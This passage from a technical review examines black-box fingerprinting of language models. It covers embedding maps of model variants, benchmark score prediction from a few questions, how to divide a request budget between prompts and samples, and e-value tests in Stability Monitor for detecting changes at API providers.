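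In the second experiment, the test described earlier, Helm and colleagues tried to identify which of 50 Llama variants had been trained on "sensitive" questions about politics. Each variant was trained on 500 question-answer pairs in total. They made some maps with politics prompts and others with prompts from topics absent from all the training data. A linear classifier did about as well with 10 politics prompts as with 50 irrelevant ones.

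A model's position on the politics map was also related to its amount of sensitive training data. Position along the direction that best separated the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.42 with that amount. On the map from irrelevant prompts, the correlation was 0.08, which is consistent with chance. With enough irrelevant prompts, the classifier still did better than guessing. Helm and colleagues attribute this to differences in wording between the training sets, which also affect responses on other topics. A successful classification may therefore reflect a change in general style rather than the sensitive information itself.

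*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* repeated the experiment with 100 variants of a Qwen 2.5 model. It added two audits of hidden configurations:

- Half of 100 versions of a Mistral model had a system prompt with an extra sentence telling the model to favour natural, time-tested approaches.
- Some of 120 versions of another model could look up restricted financial or personnel documents of a fictional company, while the rest had access only to public ones.

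In all three tasks, relevant prompts gave the lowest error, irrelevant prompts the highest, and a mixture of the two fell in between. Using more prompts helps partly because a larger random set is more likely to include an informative one. If a share $\rho$ of the available prompts carries no information about the property, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen prompts are all uninformative is $\rho^m$, which is 2.8% for $\rho = 0.7$ and $m = 10$. More prompts cannot make up for a lack of labelled models. In a simulation where the class depended on a combination of ten features, no number of prompts helped when only 100 models were labelled.

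An observer often does not know which prompts are relevant. The paper therefore looks for the main pattern of differences between the models and selects prompts that show it strongly. This selection matched the designed division into relevant and irrelevant prompts only weakly, scoring 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It still helped in the document task, where the error was close to zero with ten selected prompts but remained above 10% with about 20 rejected ones.

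Helm and colleagues' third experiment was closer to ordinary use and covered 58 models, including base models, fine-tuned descendants and models made by merging the weights of others. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each model's responses to prompts from a standard dataset, and a second classifier scored bias using another dataset. Helm and colleagues predicted each model's average score from its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough prompts, this method predicted the scores more accurately than using the average of all the other models or of the model's known relatives. It also took less time than a full evaluation with 2,000 prompts.

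The comparison omits an obvious alternative, running the same classifier on the few responses used for the map and averaging the scores. This would save about as much time, since most of the saving comes from generating fewer responses. It would also avoid the initial work of collecting and scoring responses from many reference models, which the published timings leave out.

### Predicting benchmark scores

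Helm and colleagues (2026) test how well a new model's responses to a few benchmark questions predict its score on the full benchmark, given stored responses and scores from up to 95 other models. The data come from four tasks in HELM-Lite, a public suite of language model benchmarks, and each full task has between 437 and 2,047 questions.

The method places the new model and the reference models on an eight-dimensional map, using one response per question. A linear regression then relates the reference models' positions to their known scores. The test removes the new model's whole family from the reference set so that the method cannot rely on closely related models.

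The table compares the map's predictions with three others. The first is the average score of the reference models, which uses no responses from the new model. The second is the new model's own score on the sampled questions. The third uses item response theory (IRT), which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. The figures are average errors in points on a 100-point scale.

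| Task | Questions asked | Average of other models | Score on the sample | IRT | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 4 | 9.3 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 6.8 |
| LegalBench | 64 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| MedQA | 64 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 2.7 |
| WMT-14 | 64 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
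| MATH (mathematics) | 4 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| MATH | 64 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |

With four questions, the map has the smallest error on every task. With 64 questions, its advantage is small or gone, and on mathematics its error is almost twice that of scoring the sample directly. A direct score becomes more accurate with every question, while the map's predictions are limited by how well a model's position on the map relates to its score.

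Helm and colleagues claim that the method can reduce the number of questions by more than a factor of ten. On LegalBench, the map's error is 9.0 points after one question, while the direct score's is still 9.6 after 16. But using the other models' average score as the prediction gives an error of 9.3 without asking the new model any questions, so almost all of that reduction comes from knowing what scores are typical. The result with four questions is better evidence for the map, because its error of 6.8 is well below 9.3 and the direct score would need about 32 questions to match it.

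Combining the map's prediction with the direct score usually helps, although less consistently than the paper suggests. The combination weights the direct score by the share of benchmark questions asked. On MATH, asking 64 of 437 questions gives the direct score a weight of only 15%, and the combined error is 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the direct score alone.

The choice of questions also matters. With fewer than ten questions, some random selections made the combined prediction no better than the direct score, or worse. The researchers recommend trying many selections on the stored responses and choosing the one whose map best explains the reference models' scores. On one mathematics subtask, the choice of embedding changed the error by about 20% with one question, but hardly at all with 30 or more.

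The map doesn't require a score for each response, an advantage that these figures don't show. It can estimate a new model's result on an expensive human evaluation if the reference models already have overall scores from that evaluation. It is less suited to a new model that is much better than all the reference models, because a nearest-neighbour prediction can never exceed the best reference score, and a regression can do so only by assuming that the existing pattern continues.

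All these maps require every model to answer the same prompts. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark prediction with sparse and unpaired cached responses*, remove this requirement by embedding the prompts as well as the responses. They compare every response from one model with every response from another, and give more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar. Two models that solved different algebra problems can then appear on the same map. But with few prompts, part of the distance between them may reflect which problems each received.

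The method was tested on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM-Lite, with each model given its own random questions. With one question per task, the new map's average error was 13.7 points, compared with 17.1 for the older map and 29.2 for the direct score. With eight questions per task, the direct score's error was 9.2, lower than the new map's 10.9, and combining the two reduced the error to 7.3.

The new map can also predict a model's score on a task it hasn't been tested on, using its responses to other tasks. With only ten models and data for about half the model-task pairs, the average error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for a method that fills the gaps using only the table of scores. With all 93 models, the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers created the gaps by deleting data at random. In real collections, the missing results depend on who developed a model,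 when it was released and how well people expected it to perform, so the errors could be larger.

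## Dividing requests between prompts and samples

A fingerprint requires $m \times r$ requests, so an observer limited to a fixed number of requests has to choose between more prompts and more samples per prompt. Published designs differ greatly. Gao and colleagues drew an average of ten samples for each of 20 to 25 prompts. Most of the maps in the previous section used one response per prompt, while one theoretical study of such maps collected thousands of responses from each model to each of two questions. The best split depends on what the observer wants to find out.

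### What a fingerprint costs

If the observer takes $F$ fingerprints a month, the monthly bill is

$$F \times m r \times (t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,c_{\text{out}}),$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens per request, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

Leshin and colleagues do not say, in either the preprint or the conference version, how their 800 requests divide between prompts and samples. They usually cap each request at about 10 output tokens and use one to four parallel threads, depending on the endpoint's rate limits and speed. The requests typically finish within ten minutes, which works out to about three seconds per request with four threads, or three quarters of a second with one. Strict rate limits or slow responses can stretch a fingerprint to several hours.

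We can use the average prices of the endpoints monitored in Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 study, $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Suppose each prompt takes 20 input tokens and the observer makes a fingerprint of 800 requests every four hours, or 180 fingerprints in a 30-day month.

| Output per request | One fingerprint | One month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | $0.016 | $2.82 |
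| 500 tokens | $0.49 | $87 |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then 10 of answer | $0.98 | $176 |

These endpoints were cheap. At ten times the price, the first row would cost about $28 a month. The third row assumes that the provider charges for reasoning as output. A low cap does not avoid this cost if the observer wants the first token of the answer, because the model has to finish reasoning before writing it.

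Longer responses also raised costs for Gao and colleagues. On their most expensive endpoint, an audit with Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14 and one with programming prompts cost $0.83. The programming audit used fewer requests, but its responses could be up to 250 tokens long instead of 50. On the cheapest endpoint, all three audits together cost less than $0.02.

Repeated sampling is expensive partly because a black-box observer has to estimate probabilities that some services reveal. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, puts the cost of checking GPT-4.1 hourly for a year at $0.14 with a method that reads token probabilities, compared with the $2.20 for border inputs. Running a standard benchmark every day costs far more. Chauvin and colleagues report that Daily-Bench, a project that did this for five services, stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

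### Estimating an average over many kinds of prompt

Suppose the observer wants to know how a model behaves on average across a large population of prompts, for instance how long its answers are. The prompts on the list are a random sample from that population. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the average answer differs from one prompt to another, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. If all the draws are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

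$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}.$$

Take $\sigma_b^2 = 1$, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and a budget of 800 requests as an illustration:

- 800 prompts with one sample each give $1/800 + 4/800 = 0.00625$.
- 80 prompts with ten samples each give $1/80 + 4/800 = 0.0175$.
- 8 prompts with 100 samples each give $1/8 + 4/800 = 0.13$.

The second term stays the same because the number of requests is fixed, while more prompts always make the first smaller. This holds even though repeated answers to one prompt vary four times as much here as the averages for different prompts. With eight prompts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from which eight the observer chose, so more samples from those prompts would hardly reduce it.

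The calculation assumes that a new prompt costs no more than another sample of an old one. If someone has to write and check each prompt, repeats become more attractive. When adding a prompt costs $c_p$ and each request costs $c_r$, the best number of samples per prompt is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If a new prompt costs as much as 25 requests, the values above give $r = \sqrt{25 \times 4} = 10$. The cost of writing prompts matters much less for a list that the observer will reuse for months, because the observer pays it only once.

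A comparison of an endpoint with its own past uses the same prompts for both fingerprints. The differences between prompts therefore cancel, and the first term is no longer a reason to use a long list of prompts.

### Detecting a small change on every prompt

Suppose an update shifts the responses to every prompt by the same small amount. The observer takes one fingerprint before the update and one after it, and adds up the unbiased energy distances over the prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how far this sum rises above its usual random variation:

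1. If the true energy distance on each prompt is $D$, the sum is $mD$ on average.
2. On an unchanged endpoint, the estimate for one prompt varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $c/r$, where $c$ depends on how varied the responses are. The deviation shrinks with $r$, and not only with $\sqrt r$, because energy distance behaves like a squared difference between two averages, and each average has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt r$.
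3. Independent errors on $m$ prompts add up to a standard deviation of about $c\sqrt m / r$.

Dividing the first quantity by the third gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{mD}{c\sqrt m/r} = \frac{D}{c}\, r\sqrt m.$$

For a fixed number of requests $N = mr$, $r\sqrt m$ equals $N/\sqrt m$, so the change is easier to detect with fewer prompts. Using a tenth as many prompts with ten times as many samples per prompt improves the ratio by a factor of about 3.2.

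Suppose the prompts are yes/no questions that the endpoint answers "yes" half the time, and the update raises this to 60% on all of them. The energy distance on each prompt is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The expected sum of the distances is 4.0 standard deviations above zero with 8 prompts and 100 samples per prompt, but 1.2 with 80 prompts and 10 samples per prompt. A test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm at roughly 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations, so the first design would usually detect the change and the second would usually miss it.

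The long list does worse because the sum ignores the direction of each change. If the observer knew that every prompt would shift towards "yes", averaging all the answers would be better. The overall rate would rise by 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5 points, regardless of how the 800 requests were divided. But the observer rarely knows the direction in advance, because an update may make some answers longer and others shorter, or change different words on different prompts.

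The split also matters less for large changes. If "yes" rose from 50% to 90% on every prompt, the sum would be almost 20 standard deviations above zero even with 80 prompts and ten samples per prompt.

Spreading the 800 requests over several prompts works better than putting them all into one, although the formula, taken literally, implies the opposite. In Chauvin and colleagues' comparison of budgets, five border inputs sampled ten times each outperformed one sampled 50 times. One likely reason is that the same update affects some prompts more than others. Another is that after an update, a border input often produces the same token every time, which ten samples show almost as clearly as 50.

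Gao and colleagues raised the average number of samples per prompt from 10 to 100 but kept the number of prompts at 25. Their power curves therefore show the benefit of sending more requests, not how to divide a fixed number of requests between prompts and samples.

### Detecting a change that few prompts reveal

Some changes affect only certain topics or kinds of request. Suppose 5% of all possible prompts would reveal a change and the observer chose $m$ prompts at random. The chance that none of them reveals it is $0.95^m$, which is 66% for 8 prompts and 1.7% for 80. If none does, taking more samples of each prompt will not help.

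The observer also needs enough samples to notice the change on the prompts that reveal it. In the yes/no example, suppose the update raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 100% on the affected prompts and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares four ways to divide 800 requests between prompts and samples. Two columns show how far the expected sum lies above zero, measured in standard deviations of the sum on an unchanged endpoint.

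| Prompts × samples | 50% to 60% on every prompt | No affected prompt on the list | 50% to 100% on just one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 2 | 0.5 standard deviations | almost 0% | 0.03 standard deviations |
| 80 × 10 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| 20 × 40 | 2.5 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 8 × 100 | 4.0 | 66% | 12.5 |

With 8 prompts, one affected prompt makes detection almost certain, but two-thirds of lists contain none. With 80 prompts, a list contains four affected prompts on average, but together they raise the sum by only about 1.5 standard deviations. A list of 20 prompts does better than either here. By a rough normal approximation, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change about 60% of the time with 20 prompts, a little over 40% with 80, and less than 40% with 8.

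The best compromise depends on the share of prompts affected and the size of the change. The calculation also treats prompts as independent. Eighty questions about cooking would be much less likely to reveal a change in medical advice than 80 questions on varied subjects. An observer who knows which prompts are sensitive needs fewer prompts, which is why Chauvin and colleagues need only five.

In long-term monitoring, an observer who checks often has reason to use more prompts than would be best for a single comparison. A weak signal can accumulate over many fingerprints, as it apparently did when Leshin and colleagues' monitor took 18 fingerprints to flag a small change in temperature. But repeating the fingerprint will not reveal a change that affects none of its prompts.

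Server variation is another reason to avoid very short lists. If one thread sends all the repeats of a prompt within a short period, those repeats may share an effect of the server's state at that time. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of this shared effect. When the observer compares the average answer between two fingerprints, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{mr},$$

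provided the server's state varies independently from one prompt to the next. Suppose $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_s^2 = 0.04$, so that the server effect has only 1% of the variance of ordinary sampling. It still doubles the total variance with 8 prompts and 100 samples, but adds only 10% with 80 prompts and ten samples.

Leshin and colleagues did not publish how they split their 800 requests between prompts and samples, so anyone trying to reproduce their detection results would have to guess. These calculations show that, depending on the split, a test with 800 requests could be very sensitive to a slight change on every prompt or almost unable to detect it.

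### A larger baseline

The two fingerprints in a comparison can differ in size. The observer collects the baseline fingerprint once and reuses it in every later check, so extra baseline samples add little to the total number of requests over many checks. Chauvin and colleagues take 50 reference samples of each border input but only three at each check.

If $r_0$ is the number of baseline samples per prompt and $r_1$ the number at each check, the variance of the difference between the two averages for a prompt is

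$$\sigma_w^2\left(\frac{1}{r_0} + \frac{1}{r_1}\right).$$

With three samples on each side, the bracketed term equals 0.67. With 50 baseline samples and three new ones, it equals 0.35, so the larger baseline removes almost half of the variance. The remaining noise comes almost entirely from the three new samples, so an even larger baseline would make little difference.

Leshin and colleagues instead use an ordinary fingerprint as the baseline. If it contained ten samples per prompt, raising the number to 100 would reduce the bracket from 0.20 to 0.11. The extra 7,200 requests would cost about 14 cents at the prices used above. If the samples in a small baseline happen to be unusual, every later fingerprint will seem to differ from it in the same way, and later checks cannot correct this. Collecting the larger baseline over several days would also cover different server loads, as long as the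 endpoint did not change in the meantime.

### When one sample per prompt is enough

Helm and colleagues used one response per prompt in all their experiments, citing convergence rates from earlier simulations of the same kind of map, but their theorems require both $m$ and $r$ to grow. They explain that the right choice depends on the distribution of responses. A second sample adds nothing if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, while a complicated distribution takes more samples to average accurately.

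One sample can be enough for a map even when answers vary, because the observer does not need an accurate average for every prompt. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of model $i$'s embedded responses, averaged over the prompts. With distances divided by $\sqrt m$, sampling noise adds, on average,

$$\frac{\gamma_i + \gamma_{i'}}{r}$$

to the squared distance between models $i$ and $i'$. If all the models are equally variable, every squared distance increases by the same amount. The order of the distances stays the same, so each model keeps its nearest neighbour. In classical multidimensional scaling, the addition stretches each axis but leaves the directions of the axes unchanged. Individual distances still vary at random around these values, and using more prompts reduces that variation.

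This argument fails if some models are more variable than others. In the earlier example, models A and B always answer 5 and model C answers 1 or 9 at random, so all three belong at the same point on a map of averages. With many prompts and one sample per prompt, A and B coincide, but C appears 4 units away from both. A second copy of C would appear about 5.7 units from the first, although the two are identical. Adding prompts only makes the observer more certain of these wrong distances. With 100 samples per prompt, the distances shrink to 0.4 and 0.57.

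This map separates C from A and B, but it can't distinguish a model with a different average answer from one with more varied answers. To tell them apart, an observer has to measure how much answers to the same prompt vary, which is impossible with one sample per prompt. A single answer of 9 could come from a model that always answers 9 or from one that answers 9 half the time. The unbiased energy distance also can't be computed from one sample per prompt, since its formula divides by $r - 1$.

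Measuring spread requires at least two samples per prompt. Sampling 400 prompts twice each uses 800 requests and gives a good estimate of how often a model's answers to the same prompt differ on average. It does not show which prompts cause the disagreement, because a model choosing at random on a yes/no question will still give the same answer twice half the time.

Rare responses require the most samples. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) that none of ten independent samples will contain it. With 100 samples, the chance is still 13%. An observer looking for such failures should concentrate requests on the prompts most likely to produce them, even though this is a poor way to estimate the model's average behaviour.

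### How many samples the theory asks for

*Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, by Acharyya and co-authors, gives an upper limit on the error of a map built from a finite number of responses. Let $\psi$ contain the true positions of $n$ models in $d$ dimensions and $\hat\psi$ the estimated ones. With a probability of at least $1 - 13e^{-nc}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, some rotation or reflection $W$ brings the two maps together so that

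$$\lVert \hat\psi W - \psi \rVert \le b\,\Big(a\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{mr}} + \frac{\Gamma}{r}\Big),$$

where

$$a = 2CL\omega\sqrt\Gamma, \qquad b = \frac{2 + \sqrt2 + d\,(5\sqrt2 + 4\sqrt\kappa)}{\sqrt{|\lambda_d|}}.$$

The norm on the left is at least as large as the error in any single model's position. $\Gamma$ bounds the variance of a model's embedded responses to any prompt, $L$ bounds the length of the vectors, $\omega$ describes how rarely the average responses take extreme values, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ measures how far the models spread along the map's weakest axis, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to $\lambda_d$. The theorem also requires the true map to have exactly $d$ dimensions and the bracket to be smaller than $|\lambda_d|/2$.

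#### Whether the number of prompts matters

The paper says that the number of prompts "does not matter", because $\Gamma$ limits the variance on every prompt. Yet $m$ appears in the formula, and its discussion section says that more prompts improve accuracy. The contradiction arises because the paper uses $L$ in two senses.

The paper assumes that $L$ limits the length of the vector that joins a model's average responses to all $m$ prompts. If each average response can have length $\ell$, this vector can have length $\ell\sqrt m$. Substituting $L = \ell\sqrt m$ into the first term cancels the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, so $m$ disappears from the bound.

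The proof, however, divides the joined vector by $\sqrt m$, just as the distances are. $L$ then limits the length of a single response and does not grow with the list. The proof therefore supports the formula with $m$ in it, and more prompts reduce the first term but not the second, $\Gamma/r$, which comes from the inflation of distances described above. The proof counts this inflation as an error even when it is the same for every model and leaves their arrangement unchanged.

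The remark is correct in a weaker sense. The paper concludes that the error goes to zero if $r$ grows faster than $n^2$, and this condition is sufficient for any number of prompts. But the paper treats the factor in front of the bracket as constant. If the models fall into a fixed number of groups of similar size, the paper shows that $\lambda_d$ grows in proportion to $n$. The factor then shrinks, so by the same bound it would be enough for $r$ to grow faster than $n$.

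#### The experiments

The main experiment used Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and two questions, one about statistical outliers and one about education and social mobility. The researchers arranged the collections so that each contained only four distinct sets of average responses, however many models it had. For each model and question, they generated 5,623 responses and treated their averages as the true values. They then drew $r = \lfloor n^{2.75} \rfloor$ responses from this pool, with replacement, and measured how far the resulting map was from the true one.

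For 12 models, $r$ was 928, or 1,856 responses per model. The error was 0.0131, and the upper limit was 0.0424. For 35 models, the error was 0.0064 and the limit 0.0101, but $r$ was about 17,600, far more than the number of different responses in the pool. Collecting that many new responses to two questions from each of 35 models would take about 1.2 million requests. At 500 output tokens per response, this would cost roughly $750 at the earlier prices.

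The limit also held in every run of a simulation that used random vectors instead of text, and the paper describes it as sharp. But the simulation sets $C$ to 0.0005, and the proof requires $C$ to be greater than 1. A valid constant would make the first term at least 2,000 times larger. The experiments therefore show that errors fall as the numbers of models and samples increase together, but they do not confirm a limit that an observer could use to choose $r$.

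Even if the limit were tight, a precise map from two questions would describe the models' behaviour only on those questions. An observer could instead use the same 1,856 requests per model to send 1,856 different prompts, which would cover far more of the models' behaviour. The first term of the bound would stay the same and the second would be 928 times larger, but for equally variable models that increase would mostly stretch the map.

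A pilot study is a more practical way to choose $r$. The observer can collect many responses per prompt from a few models, randomly split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves, and place both halves on the same map as separate points. If the two halves of a model lie much closer to each other than to any other model, the number of samples in each half is enough to tell the models apart. If not, the observer can check the same data for prompts whose repeated answers vary unusually widely, and add samples only for those prompts.

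## Monitoring a served model over time

A monitor compares fingerprints again and again for weeks or months, without knowing when the endpoint will change or whether it will change at all. Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues built for this purpose, runs in a loop:

1. The system takes a baseline fingerprint, $F_0$.
2. Every few hours, it takes a new fingerprint, $F_i$, with the same prompts and settings.
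3. It compares $F_i$ with $F_0$ by energy distance and a permutation test, which gives a p-value, $p_i$.
4. It combines $p_1, \dots, p_i$ into one measure of the evidence that the endpoint has changed since the baseline.
5. If the evidence crosses a fixed threshold, the system records a change event and makes $F_i$ the new baseline. Otherwise it keeps $F_0$.

The time between two change events is called a stability period. A public website, Stability Arena, shows these events for many endpoints next to ordinary measurements such as latency and error rates.

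Keeping the same baseline helps detect gradual changes. If the share of "yes" answers to some prompt rises by one percentage point a day, each day's fingerprint looks much like the previous day's, but after a month the fingerprint differs clearly from the baseline.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the observer skipped the fourth step and declared a change whenever a p-value fell below 0.05. On an unchanged endpoint, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing every four hours means 180 tests in a 30-day month, so there would be nine false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51% after 14 tests (less than two and a half days) and 88% after a week.

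A stricter threshold solves the problem only if the observer knows the number of tests in advance. Dividing 5% by 180 would be enough for a month's 180 tests, but monitoring has no planned end. Researchers face the same problem when they keep checking a p-value as data come in. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) connects this habit with the recent reproducibility crisis in science.

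### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the endpoint has not changed. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the amount returned on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. Nobody can expect to profit by betting against a true hypothesis at fair odds, so a large payoff is evidence that the hypothesis is false. By Markov's inequality, if the endpoint has not changed, the probability of an e-value of $c$ or more is at most $1/c$, which is 5% for $c = 20$.

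After each fingerprint, the observer can put the whole payoff into a new bet. The running total $M_t$ is then the product of all the e-values so far. A result known as Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends for online monitoring, extends the 5% limit to the entire sequence:

$$\Pr(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The observer can therefore check the total after every fingerprint and stop or continue for any reason. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

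A function called a calibrator converts p-values into e-values. Vovk and Wang give a simple family, $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$, the e-value is $1/(2\sqrt p)$. The table applies this to six fingerprints, assuming for now that multiplying the e-values is valid.

| Fingerprint | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
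| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 24.4 |

Testing each fingerprint at the 5% level would have raised an alarm at the third. The product does not cross 20 until the sixth fingerprint, and that fingerprint's own p-value is unremarkable.

Leshin and colleagues cite Ramdas and Wang's book for this step but do not publish their calibrator, threshold or number of reshuffles. These details matter because their p-value can be exactly zero, which the calibrator above turns into infinite evidence of a change. With 1,000 reshuffles, an unchanged endpoint would produce a zero about once in 1,000 checks, or every five or six months at six checks a day.

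The usual correction raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/1,001, which limits the e-value in this example to 15.8. Reaching a threshold of 20 would then take at least two fingerprints, even if the provider had replaced the whole model. More reshuffles or a smaller $\kappa$ would again allow detection from one fingerprint.

### Many tests against one baseline

For the product to keep its guarantee, Vovk and Wang require the e-values to be independent or at least "sequential", meaning that each has an average of at most 1 given the values before it. The corresponding condition for p-values, stated in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024), is that the chance of the next p-value being $x$ or less is at most $x$, whatever has happened so far.

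P-values that share a baseline do not generally meet this condition. If the baseline is unusual, every later fingerprint tends to differ from it, so a low $p_1$ makes a low $p_2$ more likely even when the endpoint has not changed. Each p-value is valid by itself, but multiplying them counts the same chance deviation in the baseline repeatedly.

As a simplified case, suppose each fingerprint is a single average with a normally distributed error, the baseline is as large as the later fingerprints, and $\kappa$ is 1/2. If the baseline's error exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations, the product tends to grow and will eventually cross any threshold. About 16% of baselines have an error that large, so the chance of an eventual false alarm is at least 16%, not the 5% that a threshold of 20 is meant to guarantee.

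Adding prompts does not remove this dependence. For yes/no prompts under similar assumptions, the energy distances at two checks have a correlation of one quarter, however many prompts the observer sums over. A larger baseline works much better. If it has ten times as many samples as each later fingerprint, fewer than 1% of baselines make the product grow in this way.

The observer could instead average the e-values, since Vovk and Wang show that an average remains valid under any dependence. But the average in the table is only 2.1, so the observer would lose most of the evidence. The guarantee also holds only for an average taken at a time chosen in advance, not for a running average that the observer watches until it becomes large.

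Neither version of Leshin and colleagues' paper discusses the shared baseline. Their rule replaces the baseline with the fingerprint that pushed the evidence over the threshold. After a false alarm, that fingerprint is more likely than usual to be atypical, which may make another false alarm more likely. Collecting a new, larger baseline after each event would avoid this.

### Changes after a long quiet period

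*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, where the aim is to raise few false alarms and detect changes quickly. A simple running product can be slow to detect a change. While the endpoint is unchanged, most bets shrink the product a little and a few increase it a lot. With $\kappa = 1/2$ and independent p-values, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per check, so a month of checks every four hours would bring it to around $10^{-15}$. If the provider then replaced the model and every new fingerprint gave the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, the product would still need 14 fingerprints, or more than two days, to reach 20.

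Statisticians have developed e-detectors for this situation, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions them alongside the methods for ordinary sequential tests. An e-detector in effect opens a new bet at every check, so some of its bets have not yet accumulated losses when the change occurs. However, it limits only how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. Leshin and colleagues do not say whether they use a simple product or something like an e-detector.

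### The controlled tests

To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues hosted models on a local endpoint and took a fingerprint every hour. After "a few" fingerprints, they changed one thing and let the monitor continue. Four kinds of change triggered an event at the next fingerprint:

- a different model family, from Qwen to Llama;
- a new version, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B;
- different software for running the model, from vLLM to Transformers;
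- quantization of Qwen2.5-14B from a 16-bit format to INT8, which stores weights as 8-bit integers.

The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints. That was 18 hours in the experiment, but would be three days at one fingerprint every four hours.

The INT8 result is the most impressive of these, because Gao and colleagues' test often missed 8-bit weights. But that test's power varied widely between models, so we can't infer from one Qwen model how well the monitor would work on others. Each change also came after only a few fingerprints, so the tests could not measure the delay that builds up over a long period without changes.

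The published paper also claims that there were no false positives. The preprint by Leshin and colleagues reports only that the endpoint was stable before each change and after its detection. Neither version gives the number or length of the runs. If each of the five examples was run once, there were ten stable periods, one before and one after each change. Ten periods without a false alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26% per period. If 16% of baselines caused false alarms, as in the simplified calculation, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing none in ten periods. Short runs would make a clean record even more likely, because the evidence from a bad baseline takes time to accumulate.

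The local endpoint presumably had no other users, so it lacked the load changes that affect commercial services. The claim is good evidence that the monitor doesn't raise alarms constantly under quiet conditions, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a commercial endpoint.

### One model at several providers

Leshin and colleagues also monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a model that several companies serve. In November 2025, the monitor recorded no change events at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, triggered one. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

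Parasail's confirmation shows that the monitor can detect a real infrastructure change from outside. Moonshot's month without events is better evidence against frequent false alarms than the controlled tests are, because fingerprinting every four hours would produce about 180 fingerprints in that time. But that month involves only one baseline, so it provides little evidence about how often a baseline is unrepresentative by chance.

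DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. For comparison, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used token probabilities to track 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate of the ten providers, at 2.2, and 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. DeepInfra was not in that study, but the gap between about one change a year and several a day suggests a continuing source of variation, such as requests reaching machines with different configurations. DeepInfra does not seem to have replied publicly, and there seems to be no newer published analysis of the Stability Arena data.

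The fingerprints could also tell the providers apart. Leshin and colleagues compared selected providers of Kimi-K2 on 27 and 28 November 2025 and found that each provider's fingerprints were closest to others from the same provider. They conclude that the nearest fingerprint "reliably identifies" the provider behind an endpoint. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one model over two days. The method also assumes that the true provider is among the candidates, because some fingerprint will be nearest even if it isn't. A change like Parasail's might also make old reference fingerprints useless.

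The divergence ratio introduced earlier divides a provider's distance from the rest by the median provider's distance. If five providers have distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, the last has a ratio of 4. Stability Arena calculates the ratio every day. During a gradual rollout of a new version, the first provider to update would stand out until most of the others had updated, after which the slowest to update would stand out.

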